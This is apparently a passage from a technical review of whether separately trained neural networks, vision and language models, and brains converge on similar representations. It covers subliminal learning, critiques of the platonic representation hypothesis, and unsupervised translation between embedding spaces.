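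Networks with identical outputs can also respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of networks that compute *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is V-shaped. A unified network handles both sides of the V with one mechanism, so training it to make the right side steeper can make the left side steeper too. In a network that handles the sides separately, the same training may spoil the left side. In experiments with this function and with Picbreeder images, the unified networks forgot much less, provided that the new training suited their organisation.

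More than one tidy representation can fit the same data. Lehman and Stanley point out that the V is identical to part of a repeating triangular wave between −1 and 1, but at *x* = 2 the V gives 2 and the wave gives 0. Two learners could therefore agree on all their training data and each have a clean, unified concept, but not the same one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, an effect in language models that also seems to depend on the details of their internals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the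 answer is sometimes cats. Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly worked only if teacher and student started as copies of the same model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect using steering vectors. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. This shift makes "cat" more likely and also changes which numbers the teacher produces, in ways that depend on the teacher's exact weights. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. A model with different weights may have an equally good concept of cats, but activating that concept would affect its numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers wouldn't make it favour cats.

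When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it produced numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. They also found that steering one model, OLMo, towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, produced with the same trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar limit for skills. Training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved a student based on the same model, but a student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

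Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting point. They trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in various ways, and counted how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median gain among them | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median gain among them |
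|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Gains are in percentage points of probability for the animal's name. For Pythia, "training data" means the order of the data, since all the models used the same text. The effect was much weaker between different models but did not disappear. Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher used each number, since in Pythia, random numbers that matched only those frequencies still passed on 40–92% of the preference.

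When students instead learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, pairs based on the same model had no consistent advantage. Those lists include probabilities for animal names, so the preference can pass through the models' shared vocabulary even if their internals differ. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names in one version of this experiment, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

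A failed transfer can also have other causes. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the prompt and on how many weights they allowed to change. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it even then. The experiments support the view that each model encodes traits partly in its own way, but they don't reliably measure how much two encodings differ.

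### Three levels of sameness

These cases suggest three things that people might mean when they say that two learners have the same concept.

| Level | What the learners share | Example from modular addition | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Their outputs on the inputs tested | Both get every sum right | How they compute, and what they do on other inputs |
| Same family of algorithm | A general method that describes both | Both combine scores from circles at several frequencies | Which solution from the family each one uses |
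| Same encoding | The same variables in the same arrangement, apart from changes such as rotation | Both use the same frequencies in the same way | Only what the comparison ignores |

Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar computation. In the stitching experiments, networks that classified by colour gave the same labels as networks that classified by shape when the two cues agreed. However, *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that, for some simplified models of a learner, similar behaviour can force a similar structure under extra conditions.

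Two learners could encode diamond quite differently and both have a short description of the goal, because *L*(*g* | *M*) depends on the learner's own model. But behaving alike doesn't guarantee a short description. Suppose a learner predicts diamonds accurately using unrelated mechanisms for jewellery, drill bits and the bending of light. To state the goal of maximising diamond, it would need to refer to all of them and specify what counts as diamond in cases that none of them covers. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a learner has the single usable variable that step 2 requires.

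## Do vision models and language models come to agree?

The arithmetic networks all learned from the same sums. A network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text have far less in common, so agreement between them would be better evidence for step 1, the claim that capable learners come to represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues reported such agreement in 2024. Other researchers have since repeated their experiment with corrected scores, far more data and newer models, and their results support a narrower claim than the original.

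### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They tested each on 19 image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result on it. They then grouped models of similar ability and measured the similarity within each group, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score (*k* = 10) on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

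This evidence is narrower than it sounds, because 61 of the 78 models were fairly small networks of two closely related designs. One of these was untrained, and of the other 60, some had learned from real photographs and others from synthetic images. Some of the weak models may have differed from one another mainly because they had learned from very different pictures.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score is the fraction of those ten images whose captions are also among the ten nearest captions. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have only one neighbour in common, a harbour, the score for the lighthouse is 0.1.

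The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). Those that predicted web text better tended to agree more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more closely with the language models. Agreement was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, and fell after CLIP had further training to classify images. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or text, also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

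The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. That is roughly 16 times chance, but it means the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

The trend also depended on some choices of method. Besides setting CKA aside, Huh and colleagues averaged the activations over all of each caption's tokens, because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. The trend was clearer for small *k*.

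Part of the gap could come from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Huh and colleagues took images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths. Agreement rose with caption length.

### Limits that the authors acknowledged

Longer captions can't close the gap completely if some information exists in only one modality. Huh and colleagues doubted that language could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggested that two representations would agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. They didn't know whether the limit would matter in practice.

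They also restricted the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane might share very little, because each can use shortcuts suited to its own job. They saw no comparable convergence in robotics yet, and they acknowledged that models might look alike partly because researchers prefer human-like systems and designs that suit the available hardware.

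### Correcting for width and depth

More capable language models are usually wider and deeper, and both differences can raise similarity scores by chance, as described earlier. In the Wikipedia experiment, the widest layers had eight times as many neurons as there were captions.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with the following procedure.

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *s*.
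2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle at every layer, search all the pairs again and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and find the threshold *t* that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*.

Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.85 and shuffled captions give a threshold of 0.80. The corrected score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. A mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would fall only to 0.14.

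The correction is also useful for models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share a partial signal, however weak, their measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider for a fixed number of inputs. Two wide models can therefore seem nearly identical when they have only a little in common.

They applied the procedure to 204 pairs, each pairing one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

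| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.86 is compatible with the very weak trend in CKA that Huh and colleagues described, because correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not by how much. After correction, Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase in CKA with model size, although a correlation of 0.45 is still some way above zero.

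Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It holds that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other. The networks don't seem to agree on how close, because when Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby items, no agreement remained after correction. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the platonic one, since networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on which items are close.

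### A larger gallery

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues questioned a different part of the experiment, its small collection of 1,024 Wikipedia images. In a collection that size, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If there are only a few cars, both models may match a car with the same other car because nothing closer is available. In a collection of a million, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Their choices would then differ, though both are reasonable.

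Koepke and colleagues still looked for neighbours of the original 1,024 pairs, but searched among more candidates, first a million and then 15 million. They removed duplicate images and captions as far as they could. The scores for DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA language model fell sharply.

| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 candidates | Score with 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
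| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1% of the gallery | 0.135 | about the same |

The last row explains the others. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a gallery of 1,024 items, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000. In the larger gallery, the two models still agree to the same extent on which 150,000 items are broadly similar to a given one, but they hardly agree at all on which ten are closest.

A larger gallery makes the test harder, so Koepke and colleagues repeated it with pairs of models from the same modality. As the gallery grew to a million, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59–62% of the time, and two DINOv2 models agreed 35–45% of the time. Scores for models of the same modality fell by half at most, so the harder test can't explain most of the drop in agreement between vision and language models.

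These controls have an advantage, though, because both models in a pair receive exactly the same image or text. A language model can't take a car's angle into account if the caption doesn't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Gemini, Google's AI model, write new descriptions, averaging 478 words, for the million Wikipedia images. The scores were higher than with the original captions but still fell as the gallery grew. This decline also occurred when they used other models or chose the best layers again for each gallery size.

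The size of the neighbourhood also affected whether stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2. With a million candidates and *k* = 10, they no longer did, but the trend returned when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the gallery instead. In smaller experiments with 100,000 items, agreement on the closest neighbours also fell between text and video and between text and sound. Stronger language models agreed slightly more with a video model but no more with an audio model, perhaps because the descriptions of the sounds were very short.

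### Is "local" agreement really coarse?

Gröger and colleagues concluded that local agreement remains after correction, while global agreement mostly disappears. Koepke and colleagues object that the remaining agreement is local only in a weak sense, because a score based on ten neighbours out of 1,024 can depend on little more than broad categories. If 1% of the gallery showed churches, two models could both choose the other churches as a church's neighbours without agreeing on which churches are most alike. On this view, the local agreement that remains and the global agreement that disappears are "different views of the same coarse overlap".

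The two sets of results are compatible because they answer different questions. Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models don't get higher neighbour scores merely by being larger. Koepke and colleagues showed how broad a neighbourhood has to be before the models agree on it. When Koepke and colleagues applied the correction for width and depth to their own scores, the decline remained. They also have the better evidence on what "local" means, since they varied the size of the neighbourhood directly.

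Their explanation leaves one result unexplained. CKA depends mostly on coarse structure, so if the neighbour score at *k* = 10 also measures coarse structure, the two should behave similarly. But after correction, the neighbour score still rises with capability and CKA mostly doesn't. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the original Wikipedia captions are too short to reveal much similarity. That could weaken a trend, but it doesn't explain why the trend weakens for only one measure.

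### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), Junwon You and colleagues point out that CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole collection rather than only close items, and it depends on numerical similarities rather than only on which items are neighbours. The apparent contrast between local and global agreement could therefore be a contrast between agreeing on which items are neighbours and agreeing on how similar items are.

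To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree over *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models' trees have in common.

In the earlier six-word example, network *A* placed the animals at one end of a line, the flowers in the middle and the vehicles at the other end, while network *B* swapped the animals with the flowers. Each tree has five links. Both trees contain dog–wolf, rose–tulip and car–lorry, but the two links that join these pairs differ, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

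Junwon You and colleagues applied this measure to the same 204 pairs of models, with the same correction for width and depth. Like the neighbour score, the overlap between trees generally rose with capability, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers conclude that models also converge at the global scale on which items are linked.

The tree is partly a local measure, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example, they are the only links that the two networks share. Some of the close match between the two scores therefore comes from how the tree is built. The experiment also used the original 1,024 Wikipedia items, so the objection about small galleries still applies.

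Their test of distances is more informative. They kept the shared links but gave each one a weight according to how well the two models agreed on its length:

weight = exp(−|ln(*d_A*/*d_B*)|/τ)

Here *d_A* and *d_B* are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

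| Strictness τ | Share of the neighbour score that remained | Share of the tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

Some drop was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. The figures for τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are about what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10–20%, which isn't a large mismatch. The stronger evidence is that agreement rose less steeply with capability as the test became stricter, at both scales. Junwon You and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text. More capable models agree more about which items belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those items are.

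### When several answers are right

The neighbour score can also fall even when the models agree, because one caption can describe many images and one image can have many accurate captions. The original experiment did not account for this, since it paired each image with exactly one caption.

Koepke and colleagues tested what happens when the pairing isn't one-to-one. They started with one image per caption and added more, up to 12 artificial images for each. With *k* = 10, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012. When they instead added captions, up to 11 for each image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008. CKA and RSA hardly changed. With the added images, an image's nearest neighbours were mostly other images made from the same caption. The language model had only one copy of that caption, so the caption's nearest neighbours were different captions, which counted as a mismatch.

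Koepke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measure. It may also explain part of their own result with larger galleries. Even after duplicates are removed, a collection of 15 million images contains many that fit a given caption about equally well, and the two models may select different ones. A score of 0.008 could therefore exaggerate how much the models disagree.

### Coarse and fine structure on ImageNet

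Koepke and colleagues ran a better test of fine structure, one that doesn't depend on finding the same few neighbours. They used photographs from ImageNet, whose category labels allowed them to separate differences between categories from differences within them. Gemini wrote captions of up to about 1,000 words, and the researchers used CKA and RSA to compare 12 language models with DINOv2. As a benchmark, they measured how well vision models agreed with one another on the same photographs.

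| Measure | Agreement between vision and language, as a share of agreement between vision models |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pairs of images | 51–58% |
| RSA within each category | 77–85% |
| RSA between category averages | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models) |

CKA shows almost as much agreement between a vision model and a language model reading descriptions of the images as between two vision models, but RSA over all pairs of images shows only a little more than half the agreement it shows between two vision models. RSA compares the ranking of every distance, whereas CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the images vary most.

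Koepke and colleagues confirmed this by reducing each representation to its strongest directions. Between one vision model and one language model, RSA was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the top three directions, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Between two vision models, restoring them reduced RSA by only 0.02. Each model's own ordering of the images depends on its weaker directions, so they aren't just noise, but the vision model and the language model differ in the details of that ordering.

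Agreement rose with caption length but stopped rising at 100–250 words, well below the level that vision models reached with one another. The limit that Huh and colleagues had anticipated therefore does matter in practice, and short captions don't seem to explain all of it. Even Gemini's longest captions may have left out the visual details that DINOv2 relies on.

RSA within categories is 77–85%, much higher than the figure for all pairs. This doesn't fit the simple account that the models agree about categories and disagree about everything inside them. With 1,000 categories of equal size, only about one pair of images in a thousand comes from the same category, so the score for all pairs depends almost entirely on images from different categories. Yet agreement is also high when each category is reduced to its average, so much of the disagreement must come from how individual images differ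 from their category's average. For example, a vision model might place a dog on a beach closer to a boat than it places a dog in a kitchen, while a language model might not.

### Do newer language models follow the trend?

The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 more recent ones. They returned to the original 1,024 images and *k* = 10, fitted a straight line to the older models, and tested how well it predicted the newer ones' agreement with DINOv2. They report the fit as

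*R*² = 1 − (sum of the line's squared errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means the line predicts the newer models' scores less accurately than their average would.

| Test of the language model | *R*² for the older models | *R*² for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
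| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on the two tests closest to what language models learn in training, but not on the other four. A negative *R*² alone doesn't show that agreement has stopped rising, since a line with the right slope can still be too high or too low. But Koepke and colleagues also drew smoothed curves for CKA and RSA, which flattened among the most capable models. Newer models trained only to predict text didn't follow the line either, so later training in following instructions doesn't explain the mismatch. All these comparisons used versions of DINOv2, and agreement might have kept rising if the vision models had improved too.

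Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that captions affect how closely a language model's agreement with a vision model tracks its ability. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several image collections. On the Wikipedia images, which have short, untidy captions, agreement had a correlation of 0.46 with MMLU scores. On DOCCI, which has careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Agreement also had a correlation of 0.73 with ARC scores, but no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a math test. Mathematical skill may have little to do with the kind of knowledge that photographs also provide.

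This doesn't fully contradict the earlier result. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across older and newer models, and that correlation can be high even if agreement has levelled off among the best models. They also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so the agreement that rises with capability in their experiment may again be coarse.

With careful captions, vision models and language models that had never been trained together had agreement scores above 0.3. CLIP's image and text representations scored lower, even though CLIP is trained to match images with captions. Pairs of models from the same modality scored around 0.5 or more. On the Wikipedia images, vision and language models agreed mainly in later layers. About 100 dimensions captured most of this agreement, out of the 1,536–5,120 in the language models.

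Capability may not be the main cause of agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) that agrees with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size do. It was trained with a different objective from the usual one of predicting the next token. If that difference explains the closer agreement, then agreement depends partly on the training objective, and a more capable model with another objective might agree less.

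### What survives

Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, said before the two main critiques appeared that vision and language models agree because "they're both shadows of the same world". He added that half of the research community found the hypothesis obvious and the other half found it obviously wrong, and that he and his co-authors were happy with that response. Both remarks come from a Quanta Magazine article excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. Isola later discussed the disagreements with Koepke and colleagues, who thank him in their paper.

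There is now little doubt that vision models and language models agree to some extent. Junwon You and colleagues found more shared neighbours than chance would produce in all 204 pairs of models, even after correcting for width and depth. This agreement can also affect what models do. Murphy and Brostow took the direction that separates "elephant" from "dog" in a language model trained only on text. They rotated it into the image-processing part of another model and added it to a photograph of a dog, and the second model then identified the animal as an elephant. But the second model was trained on images and text together, so this is weaker evidence than a transfer to a model trained only on images would be.

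Among older language models, the more capable ones agree more with vision models, provided that the comparison uses broad neighbourhoods. For the newest language models, whether this holds depends on the captions and on how researchers measure capability. There is little evidence that vision and language models are approaching a single representation with the same distances and fine structure.

This partly supports step 1 of the argument about goals. A vision model and a language model may both place gemstones near other gemstones and far from churches, but a goal of maximising diamond also requires distinguishing diamond from cut glass. Agreement on broad neighbourhoods doesn't show that both models make that distinction, though both may make it even if they disagree on fine structure.

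## Translating between embedding spaces without paired examples

In the experiments on vision and language models, researchers knew which caption belonged to which image. A stricter test is to withhold that information. If two representations have the same shape, researchers should be able to match the points in one to the points in the other using shape alone.

Suppose one model places "dog", "wolf" and "car" at the corners of a triangle with sides of 3, 9 and 10. A second model places three unlabelled points at the corners of a triangle with sides of 3.2, 8.8 and 10.1. There are six ways to pair the corners, but only one pairs every side with a side of similar length, so the triangles identify all three words. If both triangles were equilateral, all six pairings would fit equally well. The test therefore needs shapes that are irregular as well as similar. In general, the task is to find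 the matching π that minimises

Σ*ᵢⱼ* (*d_A*(*i*, *j*) − *d_B*(π(*i*), π(*j*)))²

where *d_A* and *d_B* are the distances between items in the two representations. Ten items already have 3,628,800 possible matchings. For large collections, researchers instead look for a single map that moves one whole space onto the other.

### How vec2vec works

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, the first method for translating text embeddings, the vectors that embedding models produce from text, between two models' spaces without paired examples. Vec2vec learns from two collections of embeddings, one from each model, made from different texts. Its training combines four elements.

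1. Adapters into a shared space. A small network for each model converts its embeddings into vectors in a common space, and another converts them back. Translating from *A* to *B* means going in through *A*'s adapter and out through *B*'s.
2. Adversarial matching. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The translated embeddings then cover the same regions as real ones, but texts about cooking could still land in the region for football.
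3. Cycle consistency. An embedding translated into the other space and back should return to where it started. This stops the translator from merging different texts, but it could still swap cooking with football on the way out and swap them back on the return.
4. Preservation of pairwise relations. Two embeddings should have the same inner product before and after translation. If football is close to tennis and cooking is not, swapping football with cooking breaks this rule.

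All of these seem necessary. When Jha and colleagues translated from the GTE model to the GTR model, 91% of the translations were closest to the right text. Removing the third element, the fourth, or the discriminators in the shared space reduced this to 0%.

### Where it worked and where it failed

They trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the embeddings of new texts and checked whether the nearest real embedding belonged to the same text. Of the five models in the main comparison, GTE, E5 and Stella build on BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa.

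| Test texts | Candidates | Different base models, translated | Same base model, translated | Same base model, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The last column shows that embeddings from the three models based on BERT were close enough to match without translation, presumably because of the models' common origin. The evidence for convergence therefore comes from the pairs with different base models, which matched about 0% of the time without translation.

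Training was also unreliable. For an unrelated pair, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. The main results use the best of several runs. Translation to and from CLIP, the image–text model, was much less accurate. Between 0% and 35% of translations into CLIP's space matched the right text, as did between 0% and 72% of translations out of it.

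The medical records are especially relevant to the argument about goals because they test concepts that were rare in the translator's training. Jha and colleagues report that the translations preserved information about conditions such as alveolar periostitis, a term that never appeared in the training texts, and they take this as evidence of a universal representation. But much of the medical meaning was lost in translation between models with different base models. The ten disease descriptions nearest to a translated record included a correct one only 9–36% of the time, compared with 76–100% for the models' own embeddings.

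The method also depends on similar data. The embedding models had different training sets, but the two text collections used to fit each translator came from one source. If one collection had been about sport and the other about law, even two copies of the same model would have produced differently shaped clouds of points, and the adversarial step would still have trained the translator to match them.

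### A rotation is nearly enough

Vec2vec's networks can bend and stretch a space, so their success doesn't show how complicated the map has to be. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced them with a method that looks for a rotation. It first groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the two spaces by comparing the similarities between clusters within each space. The matched clusters serve as anchors, as in relative representations. Each text in one space gets an approximate partner, which is the average embedding of the 50 texts in the other space whose similarities to the anchors are closest to its own. The method calculates the best rotation from these rough pairs, uses it to find better partners, and repeats.

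This simpler method found the right text 96–100% of the time for all 20 ordered pairs of the same five models. It used 60,000 sentences instead of two million and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. For GTE and GTR, it sometimes settled on a worse solution with about 90% accuracy, but using 30 clusters made this rare. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it isn't exactly a rotation, but it can't distort the space much.

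Translation can be this accurate without the spaces having identical shapes. After Dar subtracted each space's average vector, the cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one was only 0.49–0.71. That is still enough to pick out the right text, because unrelated vectors in so many dimensions have cosines near zero. The result fits the earlier finding that networks are more alike in which items they group together than in the exact distances between them.

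Cosines calculated without first subtracting the average embedding can be very misleading, because all of a model's embeddings share a large common component. A translation can be close to the right embedding just because it is close to all of them. One baseline that Jha and colleagues tested reached a cosine of 0.85 while matching almost none of the texts correctly.

### Matching images to words

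Text models share a modality and usually much of their training data. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried the harder task of matching vision models with language models. For each category, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of its photographs and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming it. They then looked for the matching between the two sets of averages that best preserved the distances between categories.

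With ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries, most combinations of models did better than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2 did best, scoring 80% on one set of photographs and 100% on another. It had learned without text, so this is strong evidence that the models shared some structure without sharing training data. However, people had chosen the categories and sorted the photographs into them.

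Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairings to select the categories on which the models agreed best, but accuracy still fell as the number of categories grew. They found sets of fewer than 40 categories that matched accurately. For larger sets, their algorithm couldn't guarantee that it had found the best matching, so some errors may reflect the difficulty of the search. When they also withheld the category labels and let an algorithm sort the photographs into ten groups, the best accuracy was 51%.

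Some of the agreement may come from similarities already present in the images rather than from what the models learned. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, similarity fell steadily, as it should if the models agree. But it also fell, more weakly, with an untrained vision network and even with raw pixel values. Photographs of animals, for example, often have green backgrounds, so they resemble one another before any learning takes place. *Back into Plato's Cave* argues that blind matching works only in restricted settings and doesn't scale to realistic data, which is consistent with the fall in agreement on large galleries.

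### One rotation for images and text

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared OpenAI's CLIP models, which learned from images and text together, with a CLIP model trained on a different dataset and with two other image–text models, SigLIP and FLAVA. Unlike the previous methods, theirs uses paired examples, because it fits a rotation to two models' embeddings of the same photographs. The same rotation also aligned the models' text embeddings, even though no text was used to fit it.

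This is surprising because such models keep their image and text embeddings in separate regions of the space, so a map could fit every image and still misplace the text. More flexible maps fitted the images better than a rotation did but transferred poorly to text. The rotation raised the cosine similarity between matching image embeddings from near zero to about 0.8–0.9. Photographs of 10–15 breeds of cat and dog were enough to fit it, and a rotation fitted on pets also worked on a general collection of objects.

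Gupta and colleagues explain the result with a proof. Let *f* and *g* be one model's image and text embeddings, and *f*′ and *g*′ the other's, with the same number of dimensions. Suppose both models give each image and caption the same score, so that *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) = *f*′(*x*) · *g*′(*y*). An image's scores against enough captions fix its position, so there is a single matrix *Q* such that *f*′(*x*) = *Qf*(*x*) for every image. Every embedding has length 1, so *Q* must preserve the length of every image embedding. If the images are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection does this. Then *Qf*(*x*) · *g*′(*y*) = *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) = *Qf*(*x*) · *Qg*(*y*) for every image, so *g*′(*y*) = *Qg*(*y*).

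The proof assumes that the models agree about images and captions, which leaves that agreement to be explained. Gupta and colleagues show that the models should agree if their datasets are filtered versions of one underlying collection and the filtering treats images and captions independently. The datasets can therefore differ, but they must reflect the same associations between pictures and words. The experiments mostly tested whether the map preserved an image's category, so they don't establish that it works for finer searches.

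### From one brain to another

A brain is a useful comparison because nobody chose its architecture, training objective or dataset. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (May 2026), Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla applied Dar's method to fMRI scans of eight people who had looked at photographs. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each person viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times.

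For each person, the researchers trained a separate encoder to turn activity at about 85,000 points in the brain into a vector of 128 numbers. The encoder learned to give similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same photograph, without using an artificial network's representation. No two people shared any training photographs. The researchers then calculated ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair of people and chose among them by how closely going from one person to a second and then to a third matched going directly from the first to the third.

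They tested the rotations on 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. The task was to take one person's response to a photograph and find another person's response to the same photograph.

| Comparison | Paired examples used to fit the map? | Correct match ranked first | Average rank of the correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain to brain, no translation | None | 0.7% | 189 |
| Brain to brain, rotation | No | 78% | 2.7 |
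| Brain to brain, through one space for all eight people | No | 82% | 2.1 |
| Brain to brain, rotation | Yes | 88% | 1.7 |
| Best artificial network to brain, rotation | Yes | 29% | 13.3 |
| Best artificial network to brain, flexible linear map | Yes | 51% | 5.9 |

Chance would give 0.2% and an average rank of 258. One person's translated vectors could also be used to predict another person's brain responses, and these predictions were 81% as accurate, measured by correlation, as predictions from the second person's own vectors.

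These results show that such correspondences can arise outside artificial networks. But two people have similar brains and a lifetime of similar experience, so they are more like two networks of the same design than two unrelated learners. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also acknowledge that all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which could have made the vectors more alike.

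Networks and brains differ more as learners than two networks do, and the match between them is weaker. DINOv2, which was trained without labels or text, gave the best result with a flexible map, so a network doesn't need either to resemble a brain. The flexible map did much better than a rotation, which suggests that networks and brains carry some of the same information but arrange it differently. Part of the gap may also come from the encoders, which processed only the brain data.

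Most research on language models and brains allows this extra flexibility. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies, of which 22 fitted a map from a model's activations to brain responses to the same material. They conclude that larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better. But when one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Larger models give the map more activations to use, so they can predict brain activity better without representing language in a more human way.

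### Which concepts cross over

For the content researchers have tested, there is often a simple map between the embedding spaces of separately trained models, and it can be close to a rotation. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers, no matter how many concepts it translates. This fixed size matters when counting the bits needed to state a goal.

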